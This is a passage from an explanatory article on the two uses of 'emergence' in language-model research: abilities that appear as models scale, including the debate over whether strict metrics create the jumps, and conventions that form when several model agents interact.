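# Emergence with model scale and emergence from agent interaction in large language models

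## What emergence means and how language-model research came to use it in two ways

In science and philosophy, emergence means that a system has properties that none of its parts has on its own. Some researchers on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the word for abilities that appear only in larger models, while others use it for behaviour that appears only when several models interact.

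Addition is the standard example of an ability that appeared as language models got larger. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 and smaller versions of it on adding three-digit numbers. The full-size model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 80.2% right, well above the next largest version, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports 8% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 1% for one with six billion. Engineers had not programmed a rule for addition into any of these models. The example no longer reflects what models can do. GPT-5, reasoning at maximum effort, scored 98.4% on additions graded to 15 significant digits in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025).

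An experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, illustrates the other use. They ran 24 copies of a single model. At each step, their program picked two copies at random and asked each for a "name" from a list of ten letters. A match raised both scores and a mismatch lowered them, and each copy had a record of its own last five encounters. The instructions never mentioned a group, and the copies earned nothing for agreeing with any copy outside their pair. Every copy still ended up giving the same letter, which nobody had chosen in advance. With three of the four models they tried, this took no more than 15 rounds.

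The addition result is a case of emergence with scale, in which an ability is absent or at chance level in smaller models and present in larger ones. The shared letter is a case of emergence from interaction, in which a group behaves in a way its members do not when alone, because of what they exchange. For addition, researchers compared models of different sizes, each working by itself. In the naming experiment, the model's size stays the same, and the shared letter depends on copies of the model learning of one another's choices. A copy on its own picks a letter with no convention to follow.

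### The basic terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that determine its predictions. They start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to improve the predictions. Engineers write the algorithm and choose the text, and find out afterwards what the model can do. Researchers measure training computation, the amount of arithmetic that training takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOPs.

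"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training computation. These usually grow together, but not always. For example, the model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier one, Gopher, but took about as much computation to train, so which is larger depends on the measure used (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*).

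Researchers usually test whether a model has an ability by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and scoring the answers with a rule called a metric. GPT-3's 80.2% on the addition test comes from a strict metric that gives no credit for a sum with even one wrong digit. Researchers put the questions in a prompt, the text the model has to continue, and for the addition test they also included a few worked examples.

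An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with memory or tools, so that it can act and then respond to what happens. The copies in the naming experiment are very simple agents, with only a short memory and a choice of letters. Other agents write software or search the web. Several agents form a multi-agent system when the outputs of some become inputs to others, directly or through something they share, such as a set of files. If 24 copies answer a question separately and someone counts the votes, the copies do not form a multi-agent system.

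### Parts and wholes

The older scientific meaning of emergence rests on a contrast between the parts of a system and its large-scale behaviour, as in a flock of birds. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path, and so gave every simulated bird the same simple behaviour. Lawlor's lecture notes, *Boids*, reduce that behaviour to three rules: steer away from a neighbour that is too close, adjust your velocity towards the average of your neighbours, and move towards their average position. Each rule refers only to nearby birds, but together the rules produce a flock that turns as one mass.

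None of the rules refers to a flock, and a single bird cannot have a flock's outline. Someone who knows the flock's centre, spread and heading can predict roughly where it will be in a few seconds without tracking each bird. Describing a system by a few large-scale variables that still predict its behaviour is called coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues regard such a shorter description as the minimum requirement for any claim of emergence, and add that this does not require a sudden change.

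Language-model researchers most often trace their idea of emergence to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), although Anderson, a physicist, never uses the word in that essay. Anderson accepts reductionism, the view that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but rejects the further belief, held by many physicists, that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. Anderson argues that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

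Anderson's main illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics favour neither the pyramid nor its mirror image, and the nitrogen slips through the base and back again, turning the molecule inside out some 30 billion times a second. Averaged over time, the molecule points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must in theory flip eventually, but Anderson knew of no measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness. Physicists call it broken symmetry when an object stays in one of two forms even though the laws are the same for both.

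This series contains two ideas that later uses of the word "emergence" separated. One is that a change in quantity can end in a change in kind. Anderson closes by citing Marx on quantitative differences that become qualitative ones, and Hemingway's supposed answer to Fitzgerald's remark that the rich are different: "Yes, they have more money." The other idea is that the new behaviour belongs to an arrangement of many interacting parts, not to any single part. Abruptness matters less to Anderson than later writers might suggest. The flipping slows down in stages, and a phase transition (a change like freezing) is perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many parts.

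### Weak and strong emergence

Anderson does not give a test for when a property counts as new, but Bedau (1997) does in *Weak Emergence*. His test applies to systems whose parts change state according to some rule, and to large-scale properties that consist entirely of facts about those parts. Such a property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions outside the rule's control, including the starting state, "but only by simulation", that is, by applying the rule step by step and observing the result.

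Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five living cells. It grows wildly, throwing off smaller patterns that travel across the grid, and settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would stop growing was to run the game.

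Bedau treats this as a fact about derivations rather than human ignorance, since even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps. But nobody had proved that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and the same is true of nearly every other example. Bedau admits this and answers that a claim can have good empirical support without a proof. That is reasonable, but it loosens the standard. In practice, people call a property weakly emergent when it follows from the parts and their interactions and no one has found a way to derive it without working through those interactions. Bedau also concedes that the class is huge and may include even a knife's capacity to slice bread, given the molecules in the knife. Calling something weakly emergent therefore doesn't imply that it is interesting, let alone dangerous.

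Philosophers often mean something more radical by emergence. In *Strong and weak emergence*, Chalmers (2006) warns that the word covers at least two different concepts and that it is vital to keep them separate. An earlier workshop text, *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), explains both and calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Neither use of the word in language-model research requires strong emergence, because whatever text a model or a group of agents produces follows from the program, the parameters, the inputs and random numbers. Running the experiment is the simulation that Bedau's definition requires.

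### Surprise

Chalmers defines weak emergence differently from Bedau, as what is *unexpected* given the principles of the lower level, so his definition depends on an observer. The first person to run the flocking program may well have been astonished. By the hundredth run the flock is no longer surprising, but it still has an outline that no bird has. The jump in GPT-3's addition scores likewise surprised anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller versions. A better forecasting method would have removed the surprise without changing the ability. Whether people expected a property is therefore a separate question from whether it belongs to the whole or to the parts, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

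Chalmers argues that a property needs more than its absence from the parts to count as emergent. Filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of properties that none of their parts has, he points out, and this is surely not what people mean by emergence. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, instead treats this kind of novelty as the defining feature, and says that no one has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Chalmers's stricter view is more useful for groups of agents. Twenty-four agents can produce 24 answers at once, which no agent does alone, but this difference is trivial. To count as emergent, the group's behaviour must therefore also result from what its members exchange.

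### Two lines of descent

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the word "emergence" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877. When the word reached research on neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, it described a property of a whole that arises from its parts. The physicist John Hopfield, for example, argued in 1982 that a memory could be a collective property of many simple artificial neurons.

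Research on multi-agent systems, which began in the 1980s and 1990s, adopted the same meaning. In a footnote, Bedau lists titles from a few books at hand, including "Emergent Colonization in an Artificial Ecology" and a simulation study of "Emergent Social Structures", both from 1992. Bedau's second example is also a population of agents. Norman Packard had built a world of simulated creatures that look for food, reproduce and pass on their genes with random changes. When the rate of those changes could evolve, it tended to fall to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, although nothing in the program set that range as a goal.

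When language models entered this field as a new kind of agent, researchers carried the old vocabulary over. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that they did so without the theory behind it. That criticism does not apply to Ashery and colleagues, who base their predictions on the naming game, an established model of how conventions form. They describe the group's arrival at one letter out of ten as symmetry breaking, which applies Anderson's idea to agents instead of atoms.

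The other line is much shorter. In a 2021 report on "foundation models", large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, Bommasani and colleagues used emergence to mean behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This definition is very broad. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes in an explainer that every ability of a neural network is emergent in roughly this way, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

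Steinhardt (2021) replied that October, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, that the definition better suited self-organising systems. He instead defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, and put Anderson's title beside the definition in brackets. Ice melting as the temperature rises is one example. Steinhardt considered GPT-3's arithmetic another, since it had appeared after only a thirtyfold increase in model size. He worried that if new behaviour can arrive quickly as models grow, a risky ability such as hacking might leave society little time to respond.

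Steinhardt returned to the subject in a January 2022 blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which ties emergence to increases in scale and reserves the term "phase transition" for sharp changes. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted this definition, credited the underlying idea to Anderson, and narrowed it to abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. Their paper became the most cited on the subject and established this usage.

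In Anderson's examples, a system of interacting parts grows, and the new property belongs to the arrangement of those parts. Wei and colleagues instead plot the scores of whole models against training computation, and their definition doesn't refer to parts. Krakauer and colleagues object that very little of what this literature calls emergence is related to any technical sense of the word, and that learning, inference and compression would describe it adequately. This is a fair objection to the vocabulary, but it doesn't change the observation that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers and its smaller versions mostly could not.

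Researchers who study single models have nonetheless mostly adopted the newer usage. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey by Berti and colleagues equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities as models or their training data grow. The survey's separate section on agents uses the word in its older sense, to refer to conventions that form in groups.

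## Abilities that appear as language models get larger

### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues count an ability as emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They compare finished models that were trained separately, rather than following one model as it grows. Each point on their graphs shows one model's training computation and benchmark score. An appendix plots scores against the number of parameters instead, and the curves look similar because most developers at the time increased parameters and training computation roughly in step. Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against the amount of training data because many developers used the same amount for every size of model.

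"Not present" means a score close to that of guessing, which is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost zero when the model has to write the answer to a sum. "Present" means a score well above that. The definition sets no minimum increase in score and no maximum difference in size between the two models. Wei and colleagues also call a method of prompting or further training emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

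They add that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models, and they say this follows from the definition. That is true for the simplest kind of extrapolation, because if every small model scores at chance, extending the flat line through their scores gives chance at every size. But a forecaster might still predict the ability using another measurement that does improve in the small models, or a theory of what the task requires.

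### The early evidence

The usual example is still three-digit addition, on which GPT-3's three largest models scored 1%, 8% and 80%. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, so the curve has only eight points. Its steepest part lies between the last two, at 13 and 175 billion parameters. There is no GPT-3 model between those sizes, so the curve can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or built up steadily between them.

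GPT-3's arithmetic score of 8% at 13 billion parameters can be read as the start of the rise or as part of the flat stretch before it. Wei and colleagues list this as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post about their paper, describes GPT-3's scores on multi-digit addition as flat and approximately random up to that size.

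The thresholds in the paper vary widely by ability. The table gives five of them, for model families from OpenAI (GPT-3), Google (LaMDA and PaLM) and DeepMind (Gopher).

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
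| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering TruthfulQA questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully when a common falsehood is tempting. The questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-3 models, and no GPT-3 model beat chance on them. The smaller Gopher models didn't beat chance either, but the largest scored more than 20% above it. The largest of the six Gopher models has 280 billion parameters, and the second largest has 7.1 billion.

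In Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the way they had trained it. They proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, later scored well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. The failure of the largest model available was therefore weak evidence that more scale would not help. PaLM's curve covers only three model sizes, the fewest of these curves.

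Results on MMLU, a set of tests in 57 subjects from mathematics to law, can look very different when plotted against parameter count rather than training compute. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while much larger ones did substantially better. These larger models range from 70 to 280 billion parameters, a fourfold difference, but all took between 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train.

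### Four looser meanings

After the paper, Wei published a longer list in the blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. According to McKenzie, other researchers had cited the paper more than 5,500 times within four years. Over that time, people began to use the word "emergence" more loosely, and it now has at least four other meanings.

Some writers use "emergent" for any capability that improves in larger or newer models. Berti and colleagues, for example, use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on school mathematics problems to illustrate what studies of emergent abilities have found. They don't give the model's size or a smaller model's score, so the figure is evidence of a capability but not of how it arose.

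Others use "emergent" to mean that an ability rises suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that emergent abilities "appear suddenly" once size or computation crosses a threshold. The one-sentence definition that Wei and colleagues gave in 2022 does not require this. Scores of 0, 5, 15, 30 and 50% at five increasing model sizes would satisfy it without any jump. Wei and colleagues do, however, compare the typical curve to a phase transition.

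A third group uses "emergence" to mean an unpredicted rise in ability. Google, for example, writes of abilities that "can arise unexpectedly". Others use the word for whatever a model learns from predicting text, without explicit training. Berti and colleagues call this usage a tacit consensus in the media.

GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, meet some of these standards but not others. The full-size model beat the best systems trained specifically for the task. Scores rose with model size, and OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 on the task, so the ability counts both as one that grows with scale and as one that nobody explicitly taught. But the scores rose along a smooth, predictable curve, so Wei and colleagues hesitate to call the ability emergent.

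Researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition, which helped only in models with at least 40 million parameters. The technique is emergent under the 2022 definition, but it fails the test that an ability must appear without being taught, because the researchers trained the models to use it.

### Why an ability might be missing from small models

In 2022 Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for these results. Several proposals now exist, and more than one could apply to the same ability.

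The simplest explanation is that a task needs several skills that must all work at once. Suppose a task takes five steps, one wrong step ruins the answer, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves the whole task with probability *p*⁵. A model that gets 40% of the steps right solves 1% of the tasks. At 60% it solves 8%, and at 96% it solves 82%. These results are close to GPT-3's three addition scores, although five steps is an arbitrary choice and real errors are unlikely to be independent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a late, steep rise in the share of tasks solved.

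Wei and colleagues suggested testing this directly by building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and measuring how each one improves with scale, but they did not run the test. They also pointed out that the explanation is incomplete, since it assumes that the steps improve without explaining why. The same arithmetic also supports the objection that strict metrics create the jumps. Wei and colleagues replied that abilities also emerge on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit makes no difference. A single choice might still depend on several steps inside the network, so this reply weakens the objection about metrics more than the idea of component skills.

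Another explanation is that some networks are too small to contain the necessary circuit, a group of connected parts that together carry out an operation. A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, so a task with many steps that depend on one another may need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. This is good evidence that hard thresholds exist, but it doesn't identify one in GPT-3, because OpenAI gave its larger models wider layers as well as more of them.

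A model large enough to hold a circuit may still not form it. A network with limited capacity reduces its prediction errors most by learning what is common in its data. It learns rare material only if it has capacity to spare or if the material becomes frequent enough. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that fits this account. Gu's team mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. The model learned the biographies only when they exceeded a critical share of the mixture. Below that share, it memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The team found a similar threshold in model size when it kept the mixture fixed. A small model's failure can therefore be due as much to the other material in its training data as to its size.

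Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, suggest that larger models mainly get better at using the examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on 20 of them. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. If Lu's team is right, many of the abilities listed as emergent are the same ability tested on different material.

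Some prompting and training methods also helped only larger models. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that asking a model to reason step by step before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. Extra training on written instructions lowered the scores of models with eight billion parameters or fewer and raised those of models with roughly 100 billion.

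Berti and colleagues question whether Lu's findings are still relevant, given newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. Their caution is reasonable, but o3's score doesn't refute Lu's account. o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, so its score is little evidence of what older models gained from size alone. However, Lu's account doesn't explain why larger models make better use of examples. That improvement would need an explanation in terms of skills, circuits or training data.

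### Why size alone no longer ranks models

Claiming that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack requires a way to rank models by scale. In 2022, parameter count and training computation gave nearly the same ranking within a model family. Across families, however, a model that ranked lower on both measures sometimes did better. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, even though PaLM had also taken less computation to train. They suspected that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more computer code and more languages, and from reading numbers one digit at a time. Nobody tested these differences separately because it would have cost too much.

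Since then such exceptions have become normal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set new records. That is at most 40 times the computation Google used for the largest PaLM in 2022. Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computation. The figure includes the training that follows the initial text prediction, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there guesses that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Greater scale may therefore still contribute to the most capable models, but one can no longer estimate even roughly what a model can do from its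 training computation without also knowing when and how its developer trained it.

One possible fix is to adjust the compute axis for efficiency. If a new method achieves with one FLOP what used to take ten, a model trained that way with 10²⁴ FLOPs counts as having used 10²⁵. Researchers call the adjusted figure "effective compute", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also warns that this picture is oversimplified.

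However, the correction changes with scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer was an estimated 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 28 times at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, about 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations reduce performance at small scales and help only at larger ones. No single multiplier can correct for these innovations. They also fit the 2022 definition of an emergent technique, so it is hard to separate algorithmic progress from what researchers want to measure.

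Differences in training data complicate the ranking further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise estimates that gains from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer, are probably less than tenfold. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions may be quite different in the largest models. Still, their result suggests that two models with the same number of parameters and the same training computation can differ greatly if they were trained on different text.

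### Loss as a replacement for size

Pretraining loss looks like a better axis because it reflects data, methods and computation together. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and several other benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, after which the scores rose, largely regardless of the model's size. A small model trained for long enough could reach the same point as a larger one.

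Later results also weaken the case for plotting abilities against pretraining loss. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. Reinforcement learning after pretraining widens such gaps and, as Kaplan explains, has no effect on the pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In the same report, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss.

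OpenAI's models show a similar mismatch between loss and capability over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models and found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

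The 2022 definition works better if it applies only within a series of models whose developers used the same design, the same kind of data and the same training methods. Three-digit addition is emergent in this sense in the GPT-3 family, whatever small models can do today. A comparison between GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cannot show emergence in this sense, since almost everything about their training differs. If the definition covered all models at all times, three-digit addition would have been emergent in 2020 and stopped being emergent as soon as someone trained a small model that could add. Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, writing that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

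Using a general index of capability instead of size would still require this condition. Developers calculate such an index from benchmark scores, so a graph of one benchmark against the index mostly compares some abilities with others. The graph could show the order in which abilities tend to appear as models improve, but not whether scale produced them.

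## Whether the jumps with scale are real and predictable

GPT-3's steep rise on three-digit addition comes from a metric that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such a metric can make scores jump suddenly even when the models improve gradually. The paper defines emergence as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. This is stricter than Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, which also includes abilities that build up slowly from nothing.

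### How a strict metric produces a jump

The argument has four premises:

1. Within a family of models, the loss on each token falls smoothly as the models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law, loss = (*N*/*c*)ᵅ, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability, *p*, therefore rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls.
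3. The metric gives credit only when all *L* tokens of the answer are right.
4. An error on one token makes an error on another neither more nor less likely.

As in the earlier five-step task, independent chances multiply, so the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*ᴸ. For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
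|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three wrong tokens per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token and adds about 55 points. The slope of the curve, *L* × *p*ᴸ⁻¹, rises from about 0.02 at the top of the table to about 9 at the bottom.

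Counting wrong tokens gives a much straighter line. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. For an answer of *L* tokens, each correct with probability *p*, the average distance is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), so equal gains in *p* reduce it by about the same amount.

*p*ᴸ is also smooth, but it stays very close to zero over a wide range of scales, and a small test cannot distinguish such low values from zero. On a test of 100 questions, a model that can solve one in a thousand will score zero about 90% of the time. If the developer has also trained few large models, the graph shows a flat line and then one high point.

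Multiple-choice tests are strict in a different way. A model usually gets a grade of 1 on a question if it gives the correct option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. If one wrong option stays at 35%, raising the correct option from 10% to 34% leaves the grade at 0, but raising it to 36% changes the grade to 1.

GPT-3's published addition scores fit the formula surprisingly well. If the premises hold, the negative logarithm of the score equals the total loss on the answer, whatever its length. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to losses of about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. From the first model to the second, the parameter count roughly doubles and the loss falls by a factor of 1.8. From the second to the third, the parameter count grows 13-fold and the loss falls by a factor of 11. A single power law, with loss almost inversely proportional to size, fits both steps. Three points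 are too few to establish such a law, and the 1% is rounded, but the scores can be explained without a break between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

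They then went back to exact match and generated many more test questions. All four models now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts. This is better evidence than the change of metric because it keeps the strict metric and still finds nonzero accuracy in every model. However, there were only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the results can't establish whether accuracy rises smoothly or jumps between them.

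For other model families, they had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", the full range of scores divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most five of the 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the BIG-Bench entries appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

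Berti and colleagues question the emergence score, which by their account counts a case as emergent when the range of scores reaches 100 times the median change between models. The measure depends heavily on tiny differences between models that all fail. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80%. The range is 79 points and the median change is one point, so the emergence score is 79 and the jump doesn't count. If the first four scores had wavered between 1.0 and 1.1% instead, the emergence score would be 790 and the jump would count. The 92% figure has a weakness too, because its meaning depends on how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics.

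They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the right answer, so it changes with every shift in probability.

Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, that share rose sharply with network size for some cutoffs. In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters, and their scores jumped as the models grew when the researchers gave credit only if every label in a set was correct.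 The arithmetic behind these jumps doesn't depend on language, so it also applies to all-or-nothing scores for groups of agents.

The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump. They do not prove that a metric created any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim this. They write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and that others may be real. They add a statistical warning. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some combinations will probably show a jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to 88,000.)

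### Errors that come together

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. One possible objection is that it assumes errors are independent, which the paper admits in a footnote is false. When adding numbers, for example, one wrong carry can make several digits wrong.

The exact-match score depends on how errors are distributed across answers, as well as on the average accuracy per token. For example, when answers are ten tokens long and 90% of all tokens are right, 35% of the answers are fully correct if the errors are independent. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are fully correct. If every answer contains exactly one error, none are fully correct.

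For a single question, though, the argument doesn't require token errors to be independent. A language model writes one token at a time, and if it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the chance of a fully correct answer is exactly the product of the chances of each token given the correct ones before it. The formula's error comes from averaging over questions of unequal difficulty. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the rest. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.9, for which the formula gives 35% of questions answered perfectly, but the true figure is 55%. Mixed difficulty therefore changes the shape of the curve, but a steep rise can still come from gradual improvement. The geometric decline that Schaeffer and colleagues measured suggests that the formula is a fair approximation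 for sums.

The premise that loss falls smoothly is more open to doubt. Researchers have shown this only for the average loss over a huge body of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that the loss on a particular answer is a different quantity, and that losses vary between documents. If sums made up one token in a million, a sudden drop in their loss from 2 to 0 would lower the average by only 0.000002. The average can therefore fall smoothly even if a model learns almost any single skill suddenly. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the edit-distance curve is direct evidence against a sudden change, but no one has published an equivalent for most other abilities on Wei's list.

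### Whether partial credit measures the ability

If the correct sum is 4,812 and a model writes 9,812, the edit distance is about as small as it can be for a wrong answer, but the answer is off by 5,000. A computer program with one fatal typo or a proof with one false step is likewise close to correct by edit distance, but it fails. A model that is usually one token away from the correct answer is therefore no use to someone who needs that answer.

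Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgement has its own thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 paper, goes further, arguing that whether a jump is a mirage depends on the metric's mathematical form and also on what it indicates about mastery of the task.

This seems right, and it makes edit distance more useful for forecasting, because it shows progress in models that still fail, while exact match is more useful for deciding what a model can be trusted to do. Steinhardt worried that models might learn to hack before society could respond. That worry concerns attacks that succeed, and a model that gets most steps of an attack right is harmless until it gets all of them right. A steep rise in success over a small increase in scale would therefore matter in practice, even though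 *p*ᴸ explains it completely.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only below a certain pretraining loss, also tested whether continuous metrics remove the jumps. They followed three models through training on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each of English and Chinese text. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens of the same mixture, and evaluated all the models on 12 benchmarks.

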